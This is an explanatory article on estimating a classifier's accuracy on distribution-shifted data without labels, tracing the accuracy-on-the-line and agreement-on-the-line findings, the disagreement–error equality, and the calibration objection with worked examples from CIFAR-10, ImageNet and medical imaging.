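# Agreement on the line: estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

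## The problem of measuring accuracy on shifted data, and the accuracy line

Agreement on the line is an empirical regularity in the behaviour of neural networks and the basis of a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on data whose correct labels are unknown. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Its developers measure its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. Those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and the measured accuracy holds only for data of that kind.

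A hospital that adopts a classifier from another hospital has plenty of scans to test it on, but lacks a diagnosis for each one. Expert radiologists' time is costly and often unavailable, as Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) point out in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. The accuracy measured at the first hospital can be badly misleading at the second. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, includes a test of a chest X-ray model trained on children's scans from Guangzhou. The model was right on 97.9% of other scans from the Guangzhou collection, but on only 79.5% of scans from a database with images from Qatar and Bangladesh. In that database it still caught nearly all the pneumonia, but it cleared only 59.4% of the normal scans. The researchers could compute the second accuracy only because the outside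 database included diagnoses.

The drop in accuracy on shifted data also varies, so it can't be estimated by subtracting a standard amount from the original score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and scored it by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. It scored 0.802 on new scans from Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, a clear drop. At an Indiana network it scored 0.756, which was not statistically distinguishable from the Mount Sinai score, though only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia. A detector trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana. Part of the 0.931 probably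 came from recognising the hospital, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, and ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the scans, already gave 0.861.

### The task and its terms

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has several classifiers trained on the same task, a labelled validation set from the familiar source, and unlabelled inputs from the new source. The user wants to estimate each classifier's accuracy on the new source.

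Data from the familiar source are in-distribution (ID): they follow the same distribution as the training data. Data from the shifted source are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a classifier h, an input x and its correct label y, accuracy is the expected share of correct predictions:

Acc(h) = E[1{h(x) = y}]

The symbol 1{…} stands for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Agreement between two classifiers h and h′ is the expected share of inputs on which they give the same prediction, and disagreement is one minus agreement:

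Agr(h, h′) = E[1{h(x) = h′(x)}]

The second formula, for agreement, does not use the label y. If two models give the same diagnosis on 870 of 1,000 scans, their agreement is 87%, whether or not those diagnoses are correct. The user can therefore measure ID accuracy, ID agreement and OOD agreement by counting, but not OOD accuracy, which requires labels for the shifted data.

Papers often score such estimates by mean absolute error (MAE) or mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). MAE is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. MAPE expresses each gap as a percentage of the true accuracy before averaging. If an estimator puts two models at 70% and 84% when their true accuracies are 72% and 80%, the gaps are 2 and 4 points, so the MAE is 3 points and the MAPE is about 3.9%. The two scores differ more for weak models: a 2-point gap on a model with a true accuracy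 of 20% counts as 2 points in the MAE but 10% in the MAPE. An MAE from one paper is therefore not comparable with a MAPE from another. *ALSA* (2025), a more recent estimation method, still uses MAE.

No estimator can succeed on every shift without some assumption about the shift or the models. The assumption here is that accuracies on the two sources follow a simple pattern across models.

### The probit scale

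The pattern shows up in a scatter plot in which each model is one point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical. Researchers usually transform the accuracies before plotting them, using the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ. It turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 99% becomes about 2.33. The 9 percentage points from 90% to 99% therefore take up about as much room on the plot as the 34 from 50% to 84%.

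Raw percentages cause trouble because they stop at 0 and 100. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted a straight line to the raw accuracies of many models:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

The models scored between 83% and 98% on the original test set, and the line works well over that range. It fails at much lower accuracies, where it predicts 0% on the new test set for a model that scores 43% on the original, and about −56% for a model that guesses among the ten classes. A line on the probit scale cannot predict a negative accuracy, since Φ converts any number back into a share between 0 and 1.

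Recht and colleagues also give a small model of why the probit scale should produce straight lines in particular. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, and that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose each classifier j has a skill s_j and gets an image right with probability Φ(s_j − τ). That amounts to saying that it succeeds when its skill exceeds the image's difficulty plus some standard normal noise. Difficulty plus noise is again normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy over the whole test set is

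Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the probit function cancels the outer Φ and leaves a linear function of skill. A second test set with its own mean and variance gives another linear function of the same skill, and eliminating s_j leaves a straight line between the two probit accuracies. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and its intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the original and the new test set. The intercept falls if the new images are harder, and the slope flattens if their difficulty varies more. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and explicitly not as the true explanation. The result doesn't depend much on the normal curve, since other S-shaped functions would give similar lines.

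### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found their lines on close copies of two benchmarks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, counting checkpoints from partway through training. Most of the models were convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, but they also included vision transformers and older methods (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and nearest neighbours).

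They measured how well each line fits by R², the share of the variation in OOD values that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives their values for the shifts that matter most in work on agreement. Four of the datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications.

| Shifted test set | What the models classify | What differs from the training data | R² of the accuracy line in Miller and colleagues |
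|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Small photos in ten classes | About 2,000 new photos from the same image collection, chosen by the original procedure | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | As above | A second such reproduction, with different annotators | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10C | As above | Artificial corruptions of the original test photos: 19 kinds, each at five strengths | 0.990 for fog, 0.44 for Gaussian noise |
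| ImageNetV2 | Photos in 1,000 classes | 10,000 new photos from Flickr, chosen by the procedure behind the ImageNet benchmark | 0.996 |
| fMoW (WILDS) | Satellite images, by building or land use | Later years, with the score from the worst region | 0.984 |
| RxRx1 (WILDS) | Microscope images of cells, by genetic treatment | New experimental batches | Not included |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Camera-trap photos, by animal species | New cameras | 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining, 0.536 without |
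| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Tissue patches, tumour or no tumour | A new hospital | 0.40 |

The fits for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 cover 1,060 models each, so an R² above 0.99 is hard to dismiss. Older theory does not predict this linear relationship. It only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two distributions, and models could scatter freely within that bound. Instead they fall on a line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal.

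Models also stay on the line when their training changes. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and learning rate, tested networks after every pass through the data, and cut the training set to as little as 2% of its size. Each change moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line, with an R² of 0.99. The researchers conjecture that for shifts like CIFAR-10.1, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the ordinary way on the ID training set alone.

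That last condition matters because some models pretrained on other data fall off the line. It is also possible to construct models that do. If we replace a growing share of an on-the-line classifier's answers with random guesses, its accuracies on the original and shifted data fall towards chance along a straight path. That path curves on the probit scale, so the diluted models end up above the line. Accuracy on the line is therefore an observed pattern among models that people train, and is not mathematically guaranteed.

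R² can be fairly high even when the predicted order of the models is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, includes a case in which a few models with accuracies below 40% caused this. A few such models matter little in a collection of a thousand that covers the whole range of accuracy, but they could decide the result in a collection of a dozen.

### Shifts without a line

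Camelyon17 is the most troubling exception, because it is a real case of the hospital problem. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance on this task, up to 95%. Averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39, so luck in training does not account for the scatter. Altering the colours of the training images to mimic differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77. The small number of independent samples may also contribute, since all the OOD patches come from ten slides. When Miller and colleagues built artificial CIFAR test sets out of many variations on a few photos, the linear fit got much worse there too.

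With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the fit was weak (R² of 0.44), but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as a simple Gaussian model of the data predicts. Problems with the ID measurement can also weaken the fit, as in iWildCam. In an early version of the dataset, the ID test photos often came from the same burst of shots as training photos. Pretrained models all scored high on these photos, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely, so the plotted points formed a nearly vertical streak. Splitting the photos by date fixed much of this. Miller and colleagues list the newer version among the shifts with a line, but Baek and colleagues got an R² of 0.738 on it with their own collection of models and treat it as a shift without one.

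Later work has again found both positive and negative relations between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features could turn the relation negative, so that better ID accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), an image benchmark with gradually increasing disturbances, reports that the two accuracies are positively correlated. It attributes the better OOD results of larger models to their higher ID accuracy rather than to size itself. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link as so likely that it removes the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results across OOD test sets.

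### What the line leaves unknown

Where the line holds and slopes upward, the model with the best ID accuracy should also have the best OOD accuracy, so one can choose it without OOD labels. The hospital study by Larrea and colleagues suggests this can work well. They ranked six chest X-ray models, each with a small classifier trained on top, by AUC on 7,506 labelled scans from the original source. This ranking exactly matched the models' order at a new hospital. With only 50 labelled scans, the rank correlation (1 for identical order) dropped to 0.605 on average.

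A ranking does not say whether the best model is good enough to use. For that the hospital needs the line itself:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The slope a and the intercept b differ from shift to shift, even between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are both careful reproductions of CIFAR-10. Baek and colleagues report a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, and 0.768 and −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Its predicted probit value is 0.86 on CIFAR-10.1, or about 81% accuracy, and 0.70 on CIFAR-10.2, or about 76%.

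Knowing how the data was collected isn't enough to predict a model's accuracy on it, either. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of their new ImageNet test set from a single pool of Flickr photos. The versions differed only in how consistently annotators had to select a photo as an example of its class for it to be included, and a manual review removed wrong labels from all three. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the third.

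Two models with known, different OOD accuracies would be enough to roughly estimate the line. But measuring those accuracies takes labelled OOD data, and anyone with enough of it can measure every model directly. Even checking that a line exists takes labels, because ID accuracies alone can't distinguish a dataset with a clear line, such as fMoW, from one without, such as Camelyon17. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows nearly the same line.

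## Why disagreement between models carries information about error

When two classifiers give different labels to the same input, at most one of them is right. Two models that disagree on 20% of inputs must therefore have an average error of at least 10%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because two models can agree on a wrong label. If both have an error of 10%, they could disagree on between 0% of inputs (they make the same mistakes) and 20% (their mistakes never overlap). Attempts to narrow that range go back to at least 2004, and most concern data with no shift.

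### A bound from two independent models

Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation* (2004), worked with two-class problems. Suppose we train a model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and let e_x be the share of these models that misclassify input x. With only two classes, two models disagree on x exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2e_x(1 − e_x). Averaging over inputs links the disagreement rate d to the average error e:

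d/2 = e − E[e_x²]

The last term grows as the models make more of their errors on the same inputs, and it cannot be measured from unlabelled data. But the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the error must lie between (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2. A disagreement rate of 32% is compatible with any error from 20% to 80%. The upper limit is rarely useful. For example, if every trained model gives the same label to all inputs, the disagreement rate is zero however often the models are wrong.

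Madani and colleagues used the lower limit as an estimate of error. They split a small training set in half, trained a support vector machine on each half, and measured how often the two disagreed on unlabelled data. When the training examples were chosen at random, this estimate was too low, and ordinary cross-validation, which tests models on labelled examples held back from training, did better. Disagreement gave the better estimate in active learning, where an algorithm picks examples to label because they are hard to classify. Cross-validation overstated the error there because it tested the model on these unusually hard examples, while the disagreement estimate was much closer. So disagreement already helped when the labelled and unlabelled data differed, although here the unlabelled data were easier.

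### From a bound to a near-equality

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) conjectures that two classifiers of the same type, each fitted perfectly to a separate training sample from the same source, agree with each other about as often as they are right. Two such models with 10% error each would then disagree on about 10% of inputs, the middle of the possible range of 0% to 20%. The pattern held for neural networks, kernel machines and decision trees.

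Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They took a set of photos labelled "animal" or "object", relabelled 30% of the cats in the training data as objects, and trained a network on the result. The network then called roughly 30% of the cats in the test set objects. A classifier that minimised its errors would have called every cat an animal, but the network behaved more as if it drew each label at random with the frequencies in the training data. If two networks both behave like that, the second network's answer has about the same distribution as the true label, so the first network disagrees with the second about as often as it disagrees with the true label. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that the property holds only on data like the training data and degrades elsewhere.

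Their procedure needs two separate labelled training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) dropped that requirement in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network. The network's weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the examples, and compared them with pairs trained on different data. One would expect two networks trained on the same examples to share most of their mistakes, and so to disagree far less often than they err. The table gives averages for ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or from its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

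| What differs between the two runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on the same data share somewhat more mistakes than networks trained on different data, so their disagreement understates the error by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Disagreement and error are not exactly equal, but they are far closer than the bounds guarantee.

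Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks with different widths, learning rates and batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, the R² between disagreement and error was at least 0.94 in every setting. Some of that fit comes from mixing networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within a single group, R² fell as low as 0.73. In one such test, the disagreement of a single pair of networks differed from the true error by about 11% of the error's value, and averaging four pairs reduced this to about 3%.

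### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Many inputs have more disagreement than error and many others have less, but the differences cancel in the average. Inputs therefore don't simply divide into easy ones, which all runs get right, and hard ones, on which all runs guess at random, because error and disagreement would then match on each input separately. Jiang and colleagues traced the cancellation to calibration, the property that predictions made with probability q are right a fraction q of the time.

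The relevant probabilities here come from a whole ensemble of training runs. Let p_k(x) be the share of runs that predict class k for input x. Two independent runs both predict class k with probability p_k(x)², so they agree on x with probability Σ_k p_k(x)². Averaged over inputs,

expected disagreement = E[1 − Σ_k p_k(X)²]

A randomly chosen run is right about an input with true label Y if it belongs to the share that predicts Y, so

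expected error = E[1 − p_Y(X)]

Jiang and colleagues connect the two formulas by assuming class-wise calibration. This means that among all inputs for which a fraction q of the runs predict class k, a fraction q belong to class k.

P(Y = k | p_k(X) = q) = q

The expected accuracy then becomes

E[p_Y(X)] = Σ_k E[p_k(X) · 1{Y = k}] = Σ_k E[p_k(X) · P(Y = k | p_k(X))] = Σ_k E[p_k(X)²]

The first step sorts inputs by their true class, the second averages over the labels of inputs with the same share, and the third applies calibration. The result is the expected agreement, so expected error equals expected disagreement. Jiang and colleagues call this the generalization disagreement equality.

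Take 100 chest scans for which 80% of runs predict pneumonia and 20% predict no pneumonia. Two random runs disagree on each scan with probability 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the patients have pneumonia, and a random run is wrong about each of them with probability 0.2. It is wrong about each of the other 20 with probability 0.8. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement, although no single scan has an error of 0.32. (This is the error of a typical single run. A majority vote of all the runs would be wrong on only 20 scans.)

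Without calibration, the disagreement rate no longer matches the error rate. If all 100 patients had pneumonia, the runs would disagree just as often, but the error would be 20%. If none had it, the error would be 80%. These are the limits that Madani and colleagues derived for a disagreement rate of 32%, and calibration determines where between them the error falls.

The equality also holds under a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, which pools the classes before comparing shares with frequencies. When this condition fails, the gap between expected error and expected disagreement can't exceed the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which averages the mismatch between shares and frequencies over all inputs and classes. For ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, CACE was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012 when the runs differed in both data and starting weights. When the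 runs differed only in starting weights, CACE was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. The bound was loose in both settings, but it was higher in the one with the larger gap.

An ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated, with a CACE above 0.4, yet the disagreement of a single pair is often a good estimate of error. The theorem concerns the whole population of possible runs. A pair is only a sample from that population, and Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement varied little from pair to pair. Their evidence that such populations are calibrated comes from experiments, not a proof. Their own and earlier experiments found that ensembles tend to be well calibrated even though single networks are usually overconfident.

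### The calibration objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that this reasoning is circular when used to estimate an unknown error. It requires calibration to hold on the unlabeled data, which can't be checked without the labels.

They also shortened the proof to a few lines, which makes it clear how much the result depends on the assumption of calibration. The expected disagreement, 1 − Σ_k p_k(x)², is also the error the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. It is therefore a prediction of error based on the ensemble's confidence, and assuming calibration amounts to assuming that this confidence is justified. The same theorem applies to a single network that outputs probabilities.

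Kirsch and Gal found that calibration can get worse on new data, so one cannot avoid the circularity by assuming that it carries over from familiar data. They took 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photos of the same ten classes. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10 overall, and on both test sets it got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement. They saw the same behaviour with ImageNet and with PACS, a set of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven shared classes. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when users most need it.

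Jiang and colleagues had themselves measured error and disagreement on PACS and found that the two can be far apart. The table gives their results on five of the twelve shifts for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Art paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.11 |
| Art paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 0.24 |
| Photos | Art paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% | 0.29 |
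| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 0.85 |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 1.07 |

Jiang and colleagues count nine of the twelve shifts as approximately satisfying the equality, with gaps of up to 10 points. On the shift from photos to cartoons, the networks misclassify two thirds of the cartoons, but a user without labels would see only the disagreement column, where this shift looks like the mildest of the five. Disagreement is low because the networks make the same mistakes.

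After reading a preprint of the criticism, Jiang and colleagues conceded in the final version of their paper that without prior knowledge of calibration, one would need labelled test data to check it, which defeats the purpose. They maintain that calibration can probably be assumed on data without a shift, which seems fair given their results there. They also prove that calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. Suppose an ensemble gives class 0 a probability of 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. Its expected disagreement is 0.25. If the true frequencies of class 0 are 0.25 and 0 instead, the ensemble is miscalibrated on both halves, but its expected error is still 0.25.

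Kirsch and Gal's objection rules out the theorem as a guarantee on shifted data, but disagreement may still be informative for reasons the theorem doesn't cover, and their own data suggest that it is. As they included inputs with more disagreement, calibration kept getting worse, but the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. They call this an intriguing property that the calibration measures do not explain.

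### Ranking models without the right number

*ODP-Bench* later provided evidence that agreement can be useful where calibration fails. It measured calibration error (CACE) on ordinary ImageNet photos and on two shifted datasets: ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and RxRx1, the cell images from new experimental batches. CACE rose sharply on both shifted datasets and was much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R. Yet scores based on agreement ranked models by their true accuracy very well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, even though calibration was worse on RxRx1.

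This is good evidence that ranking models by agreement does not depend on calibration, but two datasets are too few to show how often such ranking works, and the same scores ranked models badly on Camelyon17. The result does not test the generalization disagreement equality, because the benchmark's scores are based on the agreement line rather than on raw disagreement, and a rank correlation measures only whether the models are in the right order.

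Disagreement rates can rank models perfectly and still be very poor estimates of their error. Suppose three models have errors of 20%, 30% and 40%, and their disagreement rates are half as large, at 10%, 15% and 20%. The rank correlation is 1, but the estimates are 10, 15 and 20 points too low. A hospital using these rates would choose the best of the three models but believe that it errs half as often as it does. Researchers still use raw disagreement on shifted data to estimate error without labels, and those estimates can be too low in the same way.

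A consistent distortion like this can be corrected if its size can be estimated without labels. The agreement line offers a way to estimate it by relating agreement on shifted data to agreement on familiar data, and neither has to equal accuracy. Baek and colleagues could therefore drop the calibration assumption and the restriction to pairs of models with the same architecture.

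## The agreement line and how closely it matches the accuracy line

The agreement line comes from the same kind of scatter plot as the accuracy line, except that each point is a pair of models. A pair's agreement on familiar data gives its horizontal position and its agreement on shifted data its vertical one, both on the probit scale. Two CIFAR-10 networks that give the same answer on 85% of the original test photos, for example, typically give the same answer on about 75% of the CIFAR-10.1 photos. Baek and colleagues drew both plots on shared axes for more than 20 shifts and report three properties:

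- When ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation across models, ID and OOD agreement have one across pairs.
- When both relations are strong, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracy relation is weak, the agreement relation is weak too.

They count an R² of at least 0.95 as strong and one of at most 0.75 as weak. These cutoffs only sort the eight shifts in their main results, none of which falls in between. Over the wider set of shifts, they report that the slopes and intercepts of the two lines get gradually closer as R² rises.

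Because the agreement line matches the accuracy line in slope and intercept, a user can find the accuracy line without labels. When the linear correlation is weak for accuracy, it is also weak for agreement, so scattered agreement points are a warning that there may be no accuracy line to find.

### The models and the pairs

For seven of the eight main shifts, Baek and colleagues reused independently trained neural networks from Miller and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 collection has 467 networks with about three dozen architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent designs. Only 29 of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The fMoW collection has 161 networks, of which 37 were pretrained on ImageNet and two started from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. The iWildCam collection has 157 networks, and the Camelyon17 collection has 269. For ImageNetV2, Baek and colleagues took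 about 50 ready-made ImageNet models from a public library (the paper gives the number as 50 in one place and 49 in another), including several vision transformers.

A collection of 467 models contains 108,811 possible pairs, which is too many to plot, so Baek and colleagues matched each model with another chosen at random. This gives one pair per model. The choice ignores architecture and accuracy, so many pairs combine a good network with a poor one, or two networks of unrelated design.

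### How close the lines are

The table gives the fitted lines, with the value for accuracy before the slash and the value for agreement after it. The last column applies both lines to a model with 80% ID accuracy to show how much they differ in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | Slope | Intercept | R² | 95% interval for the slope difference | OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
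| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 / 0.857 | −0.216 / −0.205 | 0.999 / 0.997 | −0.046 to 0.017 | 68.9% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 | −0.120 to −0.030 | 64.0% / 68.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 / 0.972 | −0.309 / −0.274 | 0.997 / 0.993 | −0.072 to 0.061 | 68.7% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10C fog | 0.834 / 0.870 | −0.228 / −0.239 | 0.995 / 0.996 | −0.077 to 0.053 | 68.2% / 68.9% |
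| CIFAR-10C snow | 0.762 / 0.766 | −0.289 / −0.266 | 0.974 / 0.974 | −0.067 to 0.047 | 63.8% / 64.8% |
| fMoW | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 | −0.042 to 0.030 | 73.8% / 75.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 | Not tested | No usable line |
| iWildCam | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 | Not tested | No usable line |

For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the agreement line's estimate of OOD accuracy is within about 2 points of the accuracy line's on five of the six shifts with a strong line. That is close, given that accuracy drops by 6 to 16 points from ID to OOD data. On all six shifts, however, the agreement line has the steeper slope and gives the higher estimate at 80% ID accuracy, and on five it also has the higher intercept. These networks therefore agree on shifted data slightly more often than they would if the two lines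 matched perfectly. This pattern may not hold generally, since there are only six shifts and four of them start from CIFAR-10, but a hospital relying on such an estimate would want to know that the errors tend to overstate accuracy.

Baek and colleagues tested whether the slopes differ by more than chance. For each shift, they drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models, fitted both lines to each subset, and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope. The interval in the table covers the middle 95% of these differences. For five shifts, the interval includes zero, so the test cannot reject the hypothesis that the slopes are equal.

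This result is weaker than showing that the slopes are equal. Lines fitted to ten models vary a lot, and the interval for ImageNetV2 is so wide that the test could easily miss a true difference of 0.05. The test also leaves out the intercepts. On fMoW the slopes are practically identical, but the intercepts differ by 0.042, which produces nearly all of the 1.4-point gap between the two estimates. The slopes and intercepts from the full collections are better evidence of a match than the test is. The intervals are more useful for showing how much the slopes can differ in a small collection. With ten models, they can easily differ by 0.07, which moves the estimate for a model with 80% accuracy by about 2 points.

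The exception is CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes are 0.768 and 0.839 and the interval excludes zero. There, the agreement line overestimates the accuracy of the 80% model by more than 4 points. This error would not show up in the unlabelled data, because the agreement points lie almost perfectly on a line (R² of 0.996). On the snow corruption, R² is lower (0.974 for both lines), but the slopes differ by only 0.004. So although the lines tend to get closer as R² rises, a very high R² does not guarantee a closer match than a moderately high one.

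### Where the accuracy line is weak

Both relations are weak on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. On Camelyon17, the R² values are near 0.25, so neither line fits the models well, and the similar slopes (0.373 and 0.381) are weak evidence that the lines match. On iWildCam, the slopes are far apart, and the agreement line fits much less closely than the accuracy line (R² of 0.424 against 0.738). A user without labels would correctly conclude from the agreement plot for either dataset that the line is unreliable.

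Two datasets are weak evidence for a rule about when lines fail. In a more controlled comparison, Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 photos and found that the accuracy line was much tighter when the noise had the same covariance as the images than when it was ordinary Gaussian noise. Baek and colleagues repeated the experiment with agreement on the same networks, and the agreement line was also stronger with matched noise. The photos and networks stayed the same, so the change in noise must have tightened both lines.

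Baek and colleagues also checked the other CIFAR-10C corruptions, pooling all five strengths of each, along with RxRx1 and two further sources of photos in the CIFAR-10 classes. These photos come from ImageNet, so they left out networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose training data might have included them.

### What earlier results do not explain

A collection of models can have accuracies that fall exactly on a line without having an agreement line, because two models' accuracies only limit how often they can agree. The agreement points could be scattered anywhere within those limits.

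For the lines to coincide, agreement has to fall on shifted data about as much as accuracy does, which requires the models to make different new mistakes. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, use this reasoning to explain why one might not expect the lines to match for models that all start from the same pretrained network. Such models could make the same mistakes on shifted data, and would then keep agreeing while their accuracy drops.

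The models' high accuracy is another possible reason the two lines match, but it seems to be only a partial explanation. Accuracy is the same as agreement with a perfect classifier, so if one model of a pair is right 99% of the time, its agreement with the other model can differ from that model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The lines would therefore match in any collection of nearly perfect models. Baek and colleagues examined every pair among the 467 CIFAR-10 networks and found that agreement is closer to accuracy for better pairs. However, pairs of poor networks, whose agreement is far from their accuracy, fall on the same agreement line as the good ones.

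Jiang and colleagues' finding that disagreement nearly equals error doesn't explain the match either, because it concerns repeated runs of a single architecture. The agreement line also includes pairs with different architectures and pairs of checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved a ResNet18 every five epochs (passes through the training data) over a 150-epoch run, and pairs of these checkpoints also lay on the line. An early checkpoint and a late one are neither independent nor equally accurate, so there is no reason for their agreement to equal their average accuracy, and in general it doesn't.

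### How the gap between accuracy and agreement carries over

The two results are connected, though. Suppose that both lines hold exactly, with the same slope a and intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) = a × Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + b

Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) = a × Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′)) + b

For a pair of models h and h′, let the gap G be the average of their two probit accuracies minus their probit agreement:

G = ½ [Φ⁻¹(Acc(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr(h, h′))

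Averaging the accuracy equation over the two models and subtracting the agreement equation removes the intercept, which appears once in each. What remains is

G_OOD = a × G_ID

Baek and colleagues derive this for plain percentages, leaving the probit transformation aside for simplicity, but the steps are the same on either scale.

Two networks might be right on 95% and 80% of familiar photos and agree on 79% of them. On the probit scale, their accuracies are 1.64 and 0.84, which average 1.24, and their agreement is 0.81, about 0.44 below that average. If accuracy and agreement under the shift both follow a probit line with a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.21, roughly the values for CIFAR-10.1, the networks will be right on about 88% and 69% of the shifted photos and agree on about 68%. The probit gap between average accuracy and agreement is then 0.37, which is 0.85 times the old one.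 Using the 68% agreement as an estimate of accuracy would be about right for the weaker network but 20 points too low for the better one.

If the two lines coincide and disagreement equals error on familiar data (an ID gap of zero), disagreement also equals error on shifted data (an OOD gap of zero). Baek and colleagues suggest that, on shifts with an accuracy line, an ensemble that is well calibrated on familiar data might stay calibrated enough for this equality to hold. But in a random sample of 468 CIFAR-10 pairs tested on CIFAR-10.1, most gaps were clearly different from zero. The OOD gap still rose in a straight line with the ID gap, as the formula predicts, so the agreement line is useful for many more pairs than the equality is.

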